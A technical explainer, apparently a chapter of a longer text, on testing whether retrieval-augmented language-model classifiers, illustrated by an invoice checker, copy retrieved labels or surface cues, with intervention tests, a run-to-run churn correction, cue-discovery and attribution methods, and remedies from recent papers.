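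## Tests that separate a shortcut from a judgment

An audit changes one part of the classifier's input, prompt or retrieval store at a time and counts how many predicted labels change. This can distinguish reliance on a cue from inability to do the task, which low accuracy alone cannot do. Every test result could have another explanation, so an auditor needs several tests, with controls.

### Why agreement with the vote proves nothing by itself

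High agreement between the classifier's labels and a nearest-neighbour vote does not by itself show that the classifier is copying. If the vote is right on 90% of invoices, a classifier that labels every invoice correctly will also agree with it on 90% of them.

Harshita Narnoli and Mihai Surdeanu made this comparison in *The Alchemy of Thought*, giving GPT-4o-mini and a majority vote the same ten retrieved examples. On news articles, accuracy was 89% for the model and 88% for the vote, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On film reviews, accuracy was 92% for the model and 72% for the vote, and kappa was only 0.44. The close agreement on news could mean that the model copied labels, or that both got the easy articles right and the same ambiguous ones wrong. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that their results are correlations and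 propose a follow-up that would change only the quality of the examples.

An intervention is stronger evidence because it breaks the link between the cue and the property. Suppose an invoice lists chairs that nobody ordered, and a clerk has already rejected similar invoices from the same supplier. The correct label is "invalid", which is also the label on the neighbours. A checker that looks up the order and a checker that copies the neighbours' labels will both answer "invalid". If the auditor changes only the neighbours' labels, the facts about the invoice stay the same, so a checker that judges those facts should not change its answer.

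*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this reasoning to hints in prompts, such as a professor's opinion. It samples a model ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The answer counts as dependent on the hint if the hint makes it at least 50 percentage points more common, and as independent if the difference is at most 15 points. The model's answer agrees with the hint in both dependent and independent cases, so agreement alone cannot distinguish them.

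### Six tests and their alternative explanations

In each test, the auditor keeps the model, its settings and the written instructions the same.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Result that points to a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The examples leave the prompt | The input | Right without examples, wrong with them |
| Comparison with the vote | Nothing, but the auditor selects inputs where the vote is wrong | Everything | The model usually repeats the vote's mistake |
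| Altered labels | The labels of some retrieved examples | Their text and order, and the input | The answer follows the new labels |
| Changed format | The layout of the input | Its content and the retrieved examples | The answer moves toward the label that usually goes with the new layout |
| Changed property | The fact that determines the correct label | The layout and the retrieved examples | The answer stays the same |
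| Removed matches | Close matches leave the store | The input and the mix of retrieved labels | The answer changes |

Removing the examples shows whether they matter, but not how. A model may do worse without them because it learned from them what the company means by "invalid". The length of the prompt can also affect individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The accuracy of gpt-5.5 without reasoning changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks, but on the tenth of questions where it dropped most, it fell by 4 to 12 points after a correction for random variation. An auditor can partly control for prompt length by replacing the examples with irrelevant text of the same length.

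The direction in which labels change also helps separate a shortcut from a judgment. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) compares labels that models gave with and without retrieved evidence. In most disagreements, the model chose the category "direct exposure to AI" only when it had no evidence. If the invoice checker's labels changed only from correct ones to the neighbours' labels, that would suggest a shortcut, but changes from wrong labels to correct ones would not.

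Comparing the model's labels with the vote is the only one of the six tests that needs no intervention. It is informative only where the vote is wrong, because copying and judging would then produce different labels. There may be few such cases, and Wang and colleagues found that models rarely overrode a unanimous vote. A model might also repeat the vote's mistakes because the inputs are hard. The first test helps check this, because if the model labels the same inputs correctly without examples, difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

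Altering the labels directly tests for copying, but changing too many of them can change the task. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the label opposite to the correct answer. Accuracy was at most 12% in every model, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were misleading and 0% when all eight were. But a model could reasonably infer from eight identical labels that the answer is always the same. Reversing every label can also change the task. In one task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), following the reversed labels counts as success.

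The auditor should therefore change some of the labels and leave the rest of the prompt as it is, including the written definition of "invalid". *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which measures how easily a follow-up message changes a model's answer, uses a control that deletes the message and keeps every other byte the same.

For the format test, the auditor moves an invoice to another template without changing its contents. The retriever might then return different records, so the auditor should first reuse the original examples to test the model alone, then run the retriever again to test the whole system. As in SURE, the auditor should count individual label changes instead of comparing accuracy. A changed label may mean only that the new layout is harder to read. A third template that isn't associated with either label helps to distinguish this from a shortcut. If it changes as many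 labels as the crude template does, the model is probably sensitive to layout changes in general and has not learned that crude templates mean "invalid".

Changing only the property being judged produces a minimal pair, which the auditor can score by pairwise accuracy. An unchanged label could mean that the model relies on a shortcut or that it cannot judge the property at all, so the auditor should also have it label the same pairs without the retrieved examples. The prompt must contain the information needed to judge the property. For example, a checker can't identify a false order number without access to the register of orders.

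Removing close matches needs the most controls because it also makes the store smaller and often changes the mix of retrieved labels. The auditor can measure the effect of a smaller store by removing the same number of random records, and can prevent the change in labels by filling the gaps with less similar records that have the same labels. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar control for trained image classifiers. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets where they were common across training and test data. Adding copies of the remaining training images did not restore accuracy, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

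A method that cannot use the cue is another useful control. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of sorting purchases into categories, keeping duplicate items out of the test lowered the accuracy of a single-nearest-neighbour lookup by up to 8.6 points. It hardly changed the accuracy of a baseline that ignored the text and always chose the most common category.

A system can also pass the removal test. *HiRes* (2026) recommends conditions for a chemical reaction by retrieving similar reactions. Excluding those with the same product as the query, and apparently from the same publication, lowered the precision of its top five results only from 0.9556 to 0.9545.

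Removing records above a similarity threshold may leave many related records in the store. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) removed records with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to any test question, but on one mathematics benchmark the nearest remaining record still had an average similarity of 0.864. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), removing near-duplicates eliminated 29% of the test records, and 30% of those left still shared an origin with a training record. For invoices, the auditor should remove records by supplier and template as well as by similarity.

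### Subtracting run-to-run variation

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes after an intervention would have happened without it. Ning and Li (2026) correct for this in *Same Agent, Different Answers* with the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. They designed it to compare a question-answering system before and after an update to its store, but the same calculation suits other interventions.

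The auditor runs each input $i$ twice on the old version, which gives the answers $L_{i,a}$ and $L_{i,b}$, and twice on the new one, which gives $H_{i,a}$ and $H_{i,b}$. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Then

$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[k(L_{i,a},L_{i,b}) + k(H_{i,a},H_{i,b})\bigr]$$

$$c_i = \frac{k(L_{i,a},H_{i,a}) + k(L_{i,a},H_{i,b}) + k(L_{i,b},H_{i,a}) + k(L_{i,b},H_{i,b})}{4}$$

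$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the agreement between repeated runs of the same version, and $c_i$ is the agreement between versions. Their average difference, $\hat{D}$, is the "excess answer churn", or how much more often answers differ between versions than between repeated runs.

Ning and Li applied this to 400 factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each one from eight retrieved web documents, first using one part of a web index and then all seven parts. They compared the answers by exact text, after minor normalisation, and by meaning, as judged by another language model.

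| Comparison | Differ between versions | Differ between repeats | Excess, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 81.19% | 74.75% | 6.44 | 4.19 to 8.75 |
| Meaning | 21.13% | 10.88% | 10.25 | 7.19 to 13.44 |

Without the repeated runs, the larger store would have appeared to change 81% of the answers. Accuracy fell by only 1.50 points, which hid most of the change. In 800 matched comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference answer and 34 started to match it, so their effects on accuracy largely cancelled out. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another with a different meaning, which did not affect accuracy.

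On 200 questions from a second dataset, the excess was smaller, at 3.00 points for exact text and 2.13 for meaning, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. Ning and Li tested only DeepSeek models, and only on question answering, so these figures do not measure how much an invoice checker would vary.

With two labels, if the checker answers "valid" with probability $p$ before a change and $q$ after it, the expected value of $w_i - c_i$ is $(p-q)^2$. A complete switch contributes 1, but a fall from 95% to 65% contributes only 0.09. The excess therefore gives little weight to small shifts. It is not generally the share of invoices whose label changed, although it equals that share if the checker always gives the same label to the same prompt.

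### A worked audit of the invoice checker

Suppose an auditor has 400 recent invoices that an accountant has correctly labeled. The checker's prompt contains the company's definition of "valid", the register entry for the order number if there is one, and eight retrieved invoices. The checker labels 372 of the 400 correctly, or 93%. The numbers in this example are invented.

The checker agrees with the vote on 384 of the 400 invoices, or 96%. High agreement alone doesn't show copying, because the vote is right on 360 invoices and a perfect checker would agree with it on all of those. The 40 invoices the vote gets wrong are more informative. The checker repeats the vote's mistake on 26 of them and gets 14 right. Without the retrieved examples, it gets 24 of the 40 right, so the examples must have turned at least ten correct answers into mistakes.

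For the altered-label test, the auditor picks 200 invoices at random and reverses the labels of the three nearest examples for each. Comparing one run of each version, 58 labels change, or 29%. A 95% confidence interval for this rate, using Wilson's formula, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.29$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from 23% to 36%. This interval is valid only if the invoices are independent. If many come from the same supplier, the true uncertainty is larger, and the auditor should sample suppliers instead of single invoices.

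The auditor then runs both versions a second time:

- For 130 invoices, all four runs give the same label.
- For 46 invoices, both original runs give one label and both altered runs give the other.
- For 24 invoices, the two runs of one version disagree. This happens for 8 invoices with the original labels and 16 with the altered ones.

Repeated runs therefore disagree on 4% of invoices in one version and 8% in the other, an average of 6%. Across versions, the average disagreement is 29%, because the 46 complete switches count fully and the 24 unstable invoices count half. The excess over repeated runs is 29 − 6 = 23 points. In this example, the excess equals the share of complete switches (46 out of 200), so Wilson's formula applies again and gives an interval from 18% to 29%.

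In 44 of the 46 switches, the checker moves to the label that the three nearest examples now have. This is strong evidence that it relies on those labels. The stored labels are normally correct, so this doesn't mean that 23% of the checker's ordinary answers are wrong.

The table adds the remaining tests, again counting only changes that hold in both runs.

| Test | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
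| No retrieval | 312 of 400 right | 372 of 400 with retrieval |
| Invoices moved to a crude template | 22 of 200 labels change, 19 of them to "invalid" | 5 of 200 change with a neutral template |
| Order number replaced by a false one | 33 of 100 pairs right | 70 of 100 without retrieved examples |
| Close matches removed for valid invoices | 30 of 150 change to "invalid" | 3 of 150 after removing random records |

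The false order numbers are the clearest sign of a practical problem. The checker can use the register, since it gets 70 of the 100 pairs right without examples, but with examples it labels both invoices "valid" in 61 pairs. The removal test suggests that it also uses the matching-record cue, because the replacement records had the same labels as those the auditor removed. But an old invoice from the same supplier might have contained useful facts, such as the usual price of a chair. To test this, the auditor could restore the matches with their prices and descriptions blanked out.

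The audit's results are consistent with the checker judging some invoices against the register and copying its neighbours' labels for others. It still gets a third of the pairs right, and most of its labels stay the same under each intervention.

### How UNMASK finds and verifies cues

The six tests require the auditor to suspect a particular cue. *UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, automates the search for classifiers that use no retrieval. Its main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method has five steps:

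1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for instance by checking whether the second sentence contains a negation.
2. **Filter them.** The system repairs or discards faulty code and merges patterns that are nearly the same. It keeps those that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
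3. **Screen the classifier.** The system selects examples that contain the pattern but do not have the label that usually goes with it. A classifier that relies on the pattern should still predict that label unusually often.
4. **Remove the cue.** GPT-4o edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label still applies.
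5. **Measure the effect.** A cue counts as verified if its removal lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the system kept ten after filtering. It verified nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two small pre-GPT-3 language models that the researchers had trained on the task. The pattern with the largest effect was that the two sentences shared more than two words. When the edits removed this overlap, the predicted probability that the second sentence followed from the first fell by an average of 15 points.

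The pattern most strongly associated with a label was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. It failed verification for both classifiers, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. The principle is right, but this case supports it only weakly, because the average drop was 7.4 points, close to that of some verified cues, and the test had only 27 edited examples, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

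On film reviews, *UNMASK* verified none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns it could test on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment classifier should use words such as "terrible". On toxic comments, *UNMASK* verified all ten patterns for both classifiers when the edits could remove several patterns at once, but only nine for BERT when the edits had to remove one pattern at a time. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified patterns to retrain BERT, which raised its accuracy on a test of misleading word overlap by up to 12.6 points.

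A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits left the correct label unchanged. *UNMASK* can find only cues that fit into a line of code, so it misses subtler ones such as topic or style. Removing one pattern may also alter others, so the measured effect of each cue is an upper limit.

The method would probably suit a retrieval-augmented classifier, since code can easily check whether six of the eight retrieved labels are "valid" or whether the nearest invoice uses the same template. Removing these cues from the prompt would also be easier than rewriting a sentence without changing its meaning. *UNMASK* did not test this.

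### Tracing evidence inside the model

Changing the prompt shows that a cue affects the answer, but not how it does so inside the model. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use attribution graphs to trace this process. Each node represents one token at one layer, and an arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributed to the second in producing the final answer.

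To build a graph, the researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which approximate each block using a small number of active units. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation terms at their values from the original run, so each unit's contribution to the score of the chosen output token is a simple sum of parts. They then add up the units' contributions for each token to get the strength of the arrows between tokens.

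The main experiments used Llama-3 8B on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones, using six measures of graph shape. Two of the six are the longest path $\pi$ through the graph and the density of its connections:

$$\text{depth} = \max_{\pi}|\pi|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{|E|}{|V|\,(|V|-1)}$$

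The graphs for correct answers were denser and had longer paths. They also had fewer groups of three unconnected nodes, and their influence was less concentrated in a single node. Wrong answers relied more on the model's early layers. Qwen3-8B showed similar differences.

When some retrieved passages were irrelevant, wrong answers had stronger direct connections from the question to answer words that came from the passages, and weaker connections among the question's own words. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model matching passages to the question superficially without working out what the question requires, which resembles a shortcut.

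They then trained a detector on the graphs to predict whether an answer was correct. Across the three question sets, it improved accuracy by 11.53% on average compared with asking Llama-3 whether its own answer was right. They also changed the model's attention directly. In the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the retrieved passages, and in the later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions with mixed passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This is better evidence than the graph shapes alone, but because they made all three changes at once, it is unclear which one helped.

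The detector separates correct answers from wrong ones rather than judgments from shortcuts, so a checker that copies the right label would count as correct. Another limitation is that the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. That is the main thing to explain in the copying effect, because attention heads select which label to copy.

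Guo and colleagues studied only question answering with 8-billion-parameter models. Their questions require several steps, so a short path may well be a sign of failure, but a classifier that finds a missing order number might need only a short path to reach the right label. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, which is generally not provided for models available only as a hosted service, so an auditor of those models has to rely on changing the prompt and the store.

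## Changing the examples, the knowledge or the training

If an audit shows that the invoice checker relies on a shortcut, its developers can choose different examples, retrieve rules instead of examples, keep the neighbours' labels out of the prompt, or retrain the model. Researchers have tried all of these, but they mostly measured average accuracy. A remedy can raise average accuracy without making the model rely less on the shortcut, or even by exploiting the shortcut. Few researchers tested their remedies on inputs where the cue and the property point to different labels.

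### Examples for the two likeliest labels

Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, started with the nearest neighbours and filtered them. The model first scores the possible labels for the new text without any examples. Its two most probable labels form the "ambiguous label set", $L_x$. If $y_i$ is the correct label of a stored example and $\hat{y}_i$ is the label the model gives it without help, the strictest filter keeps examples that satisfy

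$$y_i \in L_x, \qquad \hat{y}_i \neq y_i, \qquad \hat{y}_i \in L_x$$

In words, the correct label is one of the two, the model gets the example wrong, and its answer is the other label. Looser versions use only the first condition, or only the first two.

The baselines were the most common label, no examples, a fixed set of examples, and the four or eight nearest neighbours. On three datasets with 4 to 28 labels, the three filters raised macro F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) by 1.5, 2.2 and 2.6 points compared with the nearest neighbours. The strictest filter raised it by 3.9 points with the smaller of two Flan-PaLM 2 models and by 1.4 with the larger. The smaller model had scored 1.3 points higher with no examples than with the nearest neighbours, so part of its gain only made up for harm done by retrieval.

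Gao and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to what is essentially the copying effect. The labels in a prompt bias the model toward giving those same labels. The filter fills the prompt with likely labels, and the correct label is usually one of the two most likely.

An invoice has only two possible labels, so both are always in the set and only the second condition narrows the selection. The filter would select old invoices that the checker mislabels without help, such as a genuine bill on a crude template. Such examples could counteract an instinctive shortcut, but the experiments did not test this. The method also needs one extra model run per input, plus one for each stored example it considers.

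### Examples that resemble their own label

CLL-RetICL also uses the labels, but compares them with the stored texts as ordinary words. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CLL-RetICL*, score a stored text $s_i$ with label $y_i$ by

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,s_i) + w\,\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y\neq y_i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,y)}}$$

Here $q$ is the new text, $n$ is the number of labels, $w$ is a weight that they set to 1, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. With two labels, the second term is the text's similarity to its own label minus its similarity to the other.

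Suppose one old invoice has a similarity of 0.90 to the new invoice and is equally similar to the words "valid" and "invalid". Its score is 0.90. A second old invoice has a similarity of 0.80 to the new invoice, 0.30 to its own label and 0.15 to the other label. Its score is 0.80 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.95, so it ranks above the first. The method then takes the three highest-scoring examples for each label.

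The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large. "Nearest per label" also takes three examples for each label, but ranks them only by similarity to the new text.

| Dataset | No examples | Nearest neighbours | Nearest per label | CLL-RetICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.73 | 94.24 | 93.27 | 95.28 |
| Grammatical or not | 68.10 | 72.38 | 80.83 | 82.26 |
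| Emotions | 57.48 | 67.23 | 67.53 | 72.88 |
| BBC news topics | 91.20 | 92.89 | 90.63 | 91.47 |

CLL-RetICL also had a higher average than three other selection methods on every dataset. On grammar, it beat the per-label baseline by either 1.4 or 4.8 points, depending on which of the paper's two figures for Llama's baseline is correct, 74.52% or 64.52%.

On BBC news, plain nearest neighbours did 1.4 points better, possibly because the method passes over close neighbours. Wang and colleagues saw a much larger loss when they balanced the labels of retrieved table rows. Scoring takes almost no extra computing, since it only compares vectors.

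Lin and colleagues say their method prevents the copying effect by keeping examples at a safe distance from the input. But nothing in the formula penalises closeness, and an exact copy of the input gets the highest possible value for the first term. They did not change any labels to see whether the models copied them. The formula could also introduce a new surface cue, for example by favouring an old invoice that contains the phrase "offer valid until March".

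### Scoring examples for usefulness

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples but kept each one a correct instance of the task. Some of these correctly labelled examples still lowered accuracy, so a retriever might do better if it predicted whether an example will help.

Song and colleagues did this with open versions of Jev, the kind of decision model that Bodner tested. An encoder fetches the 20 stored examples nearest to the new text. For each example, Jev takes the new text and the example's text and label as input, and outputs the probability of "yes", meaning that the example would help to classify the new text. Examples are ranked by this probability, so one example can rank above another that is more similar to the new text.

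Scoring 20 candidates this way takes 20 extra model runs per input. To avoid that, the researchers trained a small network to imitate Jev's scores and rankings, then used it to search for a good combination of four examples.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on five classification datasets, with the network trained on the better version of Jev. ConE selects examples that lower the language model's uncertainty. DiSP trains small models to predict whether a set of examples will lead to the right answer.

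| Model | Nearest neighbours | ConE | DiSP | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.65 | 59.29 | 59.47 | 63.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.44 | 73.75 | 74.68 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.47 | 75.95 | 76.06 | 79.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.41 | 79.68 | 80.17 | 82.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.00 | not tested | not tested | 85.84 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.64 | not tested | not tested | 86.60 |

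The gains were smaller for stronger models, and some results got worse. On film reviews, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 93.23% to 91.51%. Llama-3.2-1B did much better on those reviews with no examples (89.68%) than with the four nearest (58.83%) or the four most useful (57.91%).

The small network saves time but loses some accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 79.99% accuracy when Jev chose the examples directly, about 2.3 points more than when the network chose them. Training the network took 137 seconds per 100 samples, compared with 498 for DiSP.

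It is unclear why the chosen examples help. In one analysis, Song and colleagues counted an example as useful if the model answered correctly with that example alone. A model that only copies labels would pass this test whenever the example had the right label. Jev also reads the new text, so it may favour examples with the label it would have chosen itself. The language model could then copy that label, which would make the classifier more accurate without removing the shortcut. Changing the labels of the chosen examples would show whether this happens, but the researchers measured only ordinary accuracy.

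Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, score examples with less compute by not calling a language model when an input arrives. A small network estimates which topics the input requires and which topics each example covers. For each topic, they multiply the two estimates and divide by the language model's existing knowledge of the topic, which they measure beforehand from its accuracy on the stored examples. An example's score is the sum of these values over all topics, plus a term for ordinary similarity.

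On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.25% with nearest neighbours to 68.06%, about the same as ConE's 68.11%. Covering the right topics would probably not help the invoice checker much, because an old invoice for office chairs covers the same topic as a new one whether or not anyone ordered the new chairs.

None of these scores is designed to find minimal pairs, such as two old invoices that differ only in the order number and the label. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to image tasks. A similar method for invoices would need a store that contains such pairs.

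### Rules instead of labelled examples

The most thorough way to stop a model from copying labels is to retrieve no labelled examples. Wu and colleagues' system, SLKR, stores only knowledge about the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the label definitions and the rules for distinguishing easily confused labels in separate steps. In a third step, it writes keywords for each label, which only the retriever uses.

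When an input arrives, the system ranks the labels in two ways, by the similarity of their definitions to the input and by the words that their names and keywords share with it. It then combines the ranks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c+r_{\text{meaning}}} + \frac{\lambda}{c+r_{\text{words}}}$$

Here $r$ is a label's place in each ranking, $c$ is a constant that reduces the advantage of first place, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second ranking. The system keeps the best 15 labels. It then considers only the boundary rules that link two of those labels, ranks them in a similar way and keeps up to five. A small model reads the input, the 15 definitions and the selected rules, and chooses a label.

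The table shows accuracy in percent on BANKING77, a set of customers' banking queries with 77 labels.

| Content of the prompt | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 68.77 | 61.17 |
| Label names and descriptions | 72.95 | 65.91 |
| One example per label | 74.84 | 71.62 |
| Retrieved examples | 75.29 | 70.26 |
| SLKR without rules | 77.05 | 67.76 |
| SLKR with up to five rules | 77.45 | 73.44 |

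SLKR also came first on the other three datasets with Qwen and on two of them with Ministral. The boundary rules added 5.7 points for Ministral on the banking queries but only 0.4 for Qwen. With five randomly chosen rules, Qwen's accuracy was 76.69%, slightly below its result with no rules, so extra text alone did not help. Including every eligible rule gave 77.47%, no real improvement over the best five rules, and used about seven times as many tokens.

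SLKR's main drawback is that it is less accurate than a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same queries directly with 86.01% accuracy, 8.6 points above SLKR with Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.11 per 1,000 queries, while SLKR cost $3.40 to set up and about $0.06 per 1,000 after that, so SLKR becomes cheaper after roughly 840 queries. SLKR also can't choose the right label if it is missing from the 15 candidates, which happened for 2.8% of the banking queries.

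*From Confusion to Clarity* addresses a related problem by adding labels that the model often confuses with those already on the list. The added labels and the paper's rules together raised macro F1 by up to 10.0 points over retrieval baselines on three datasets.

SLKR removes several cues that could mislead an invoice checker. The prompt contains no old invoice whose label or layout the model could copy, and whether a matching record exists no longer matters. The new invoice's wording and layout could still mislead the model, as could any associations it has with the label names. Keywords may strengthen the effect of wording, because they help decide which labels the model can choose from.

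SLKR's small models may also neglect the definitions, as the models that Mishra and colleagues tested mostly did. Wu and colleagues reported only SLKR's average accuracy and F1, which do not show whether its models applied the definitions or relied mainly on the label names. Swapping the definitions of two similar labels would be a simple way to test this.

The invoice checker has only two labels, so both would always be candidates, and any benefit would have to come from the labels' definitions and the rule for choosing between them. To apply the rule that an invoice for goods nobody ordered is invalid, the model would also need the order register. Without the register, a better rule could only specify which missing fact to look for.

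Vul-RAG retrieves the causes and fixes of vulnerabilities instead of labels. The evidence for it is better because its developers tested it on minimal pairs. However, *Revisiting Vul-RAG* found that a newer open model raised pairwise accuracy by only two points, to 0.28.

### Combining two predictions outside the prompt

Another option is to have the model judge the input without examples and then combine its answer with the nearest-neighbour vote. Biau and Boyer, in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, analyse this arrangement mathematically. For each label $y$, the combined prediction for an input $x$ is

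$$p(y\mid x) = \bigl(1-\lambda(x)\bigr)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x) + \lambda(x)\,\hat{r}(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the base model's prediction, $\hat{r}$ is the share of the $k$ nearest neighbours with label $y$, and the gate $\lambda(x)$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the neighbours. Suppose the base model gives "valid" a probability of 0.30 and six of eight neighbours are labelled "valid". With a gate of 0.6, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.57, so the label changes from "invalid" to "valid".

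The gate depends partly on a trust weight, which falls as the neighbours get further away:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j^2}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour. In the simplest version, the gate is either 0 or 1. It selects the neighbours if their expected log loss $\ell_r$, plus a penalty for distance, is below the base model's loss $\ell_{\text{LM}}$:

$$\ell_r + \zeta\,(1-w) < \ell_{\text{LM}}$$

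The constant $\zeta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the invoice in the example is certainly valid, the losses are −ln 0.75 = 0.29 for the neighbours and −ln 0.30 = 1.20 for the base model. Let $\zeta$ be 2:

- **All neighbours at distance 0.2:** The trust weight is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.08. The neighbours' total of 0.37 is below 1.20, so the gate selects them.
- **All neighbours at distance 1:** The trust weight is 0.37 and the penalty is 1.26. The total of 1.55 is above 1.20, so the gate selects the base model.

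The calculation uses the true probability of each label, which isn't available when a checker is in use. The checker's developers would have to estimate the losses, perhaps from similar invoices with known labels.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, the combination was 95.4% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the neighbours alone and 93.3% for the base model alone. The base model was a simple statistical classifier, not a language model, and its training data included random labels. When the researchers added noise to the images, all three became less accurate, but the combination stayed ahead. At one noise level, it was 44% accurate, compared with 39% for the neighbours and 32% for the base model.

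The trust weight addresses noise, which moves an input away from the store. A close neighbour with the wrong label is more dangerous for an invoice checker. Biau and Boyer note that wrong labels in the store do not lower the trust weight. A correct label that doesn't apply to the new invoice wouldn't lower it either. A duplicate of a paid invoice is at distance zero from the original, so the original gets full trust as a neighbour. If the developers estimated the losses from similar invoices, most of them valid, the gate could easily accept the duplicate.

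Biau and Boyer present their framework as a simplified model of retrieval. It leaves out the prompt and the attention mechanism, through which a language model would normally receive and use the retrieved examples. This could be an advantage for a classifier, because a base model that never receives the examples can't copy their labels. However, it also can't learn anything about the task from them.

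### Removing cues during training

Two training methods have stronger tests, though neither test involved retrieval. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on logic problems after hiding what the problems were about. GPT-4o-mini replaced each event or concept with a placeholder, and the researchers then assigned random letters to the placeholders so that the model couldn't learn to associate a familiar subject with an answer. They made the same replacements in the test questions.

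In one test, they swapped the concepts in problems so that the logic no longer fitted common sense. A model that relied on familiar associations should do worse on these problems. The table shows accuracy in percent on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no logic questions, after training on answers without written reasoning.

| Training data | Familiar problems | Swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 99.75 | 61.50 |
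| 100 examples with letters | 89.00 | 83.75 |
| 90% of the dataset, ordinary | 100.00 | 58.00 |
| 90% of the dataset, with letters | 99.25 | 91.50 |

Additional ordinary training did not fix the problem, but the letters raised accuracy on the swapped problems by 22 to 34 points. With 100 examples, they also lowered accuracy on familiar problems by almost 11 points. The loss was within 3% only with the larger training set, although Gui and Ji describe such losses as consistently within that range. On a second dataset, about cause and effect, the letters raised accuracy on swapped problems by 4.3 points with 100 examples.

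Hiding a problem's subject by replacing names with random strings can help even without training. GPT-4o scored 85.0% on familiar problems, 67.0% when concepts were swapped and 78.3% with random strings. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, however, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its score on the swapped problems from 80.3% to 73.5%.

An invoice checker could replace suppliers' names with letters in the new invoice and the retrieved ones. It would have to use the same letter for the same supplier throughout, or a duplicate would be harder to recognise. Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant, because hiding the order number, for example, would remove the evidence the checker needs.

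GRASP doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and find the strongest direction in the changes to its weights. They discard that version and train again from the start. At each step, they remove the part of the proposed change $g$ that lies along this direction:

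$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ describe the direction, and the term in angle brackets measures how much of $g$ lies along it. The method assumes that the unwanted pattern pushes the weights strongly in one consistent direction, while the task's effect is spread over many. The model keeps what it had already learned along that direction but can't easily learn to rely on it more.

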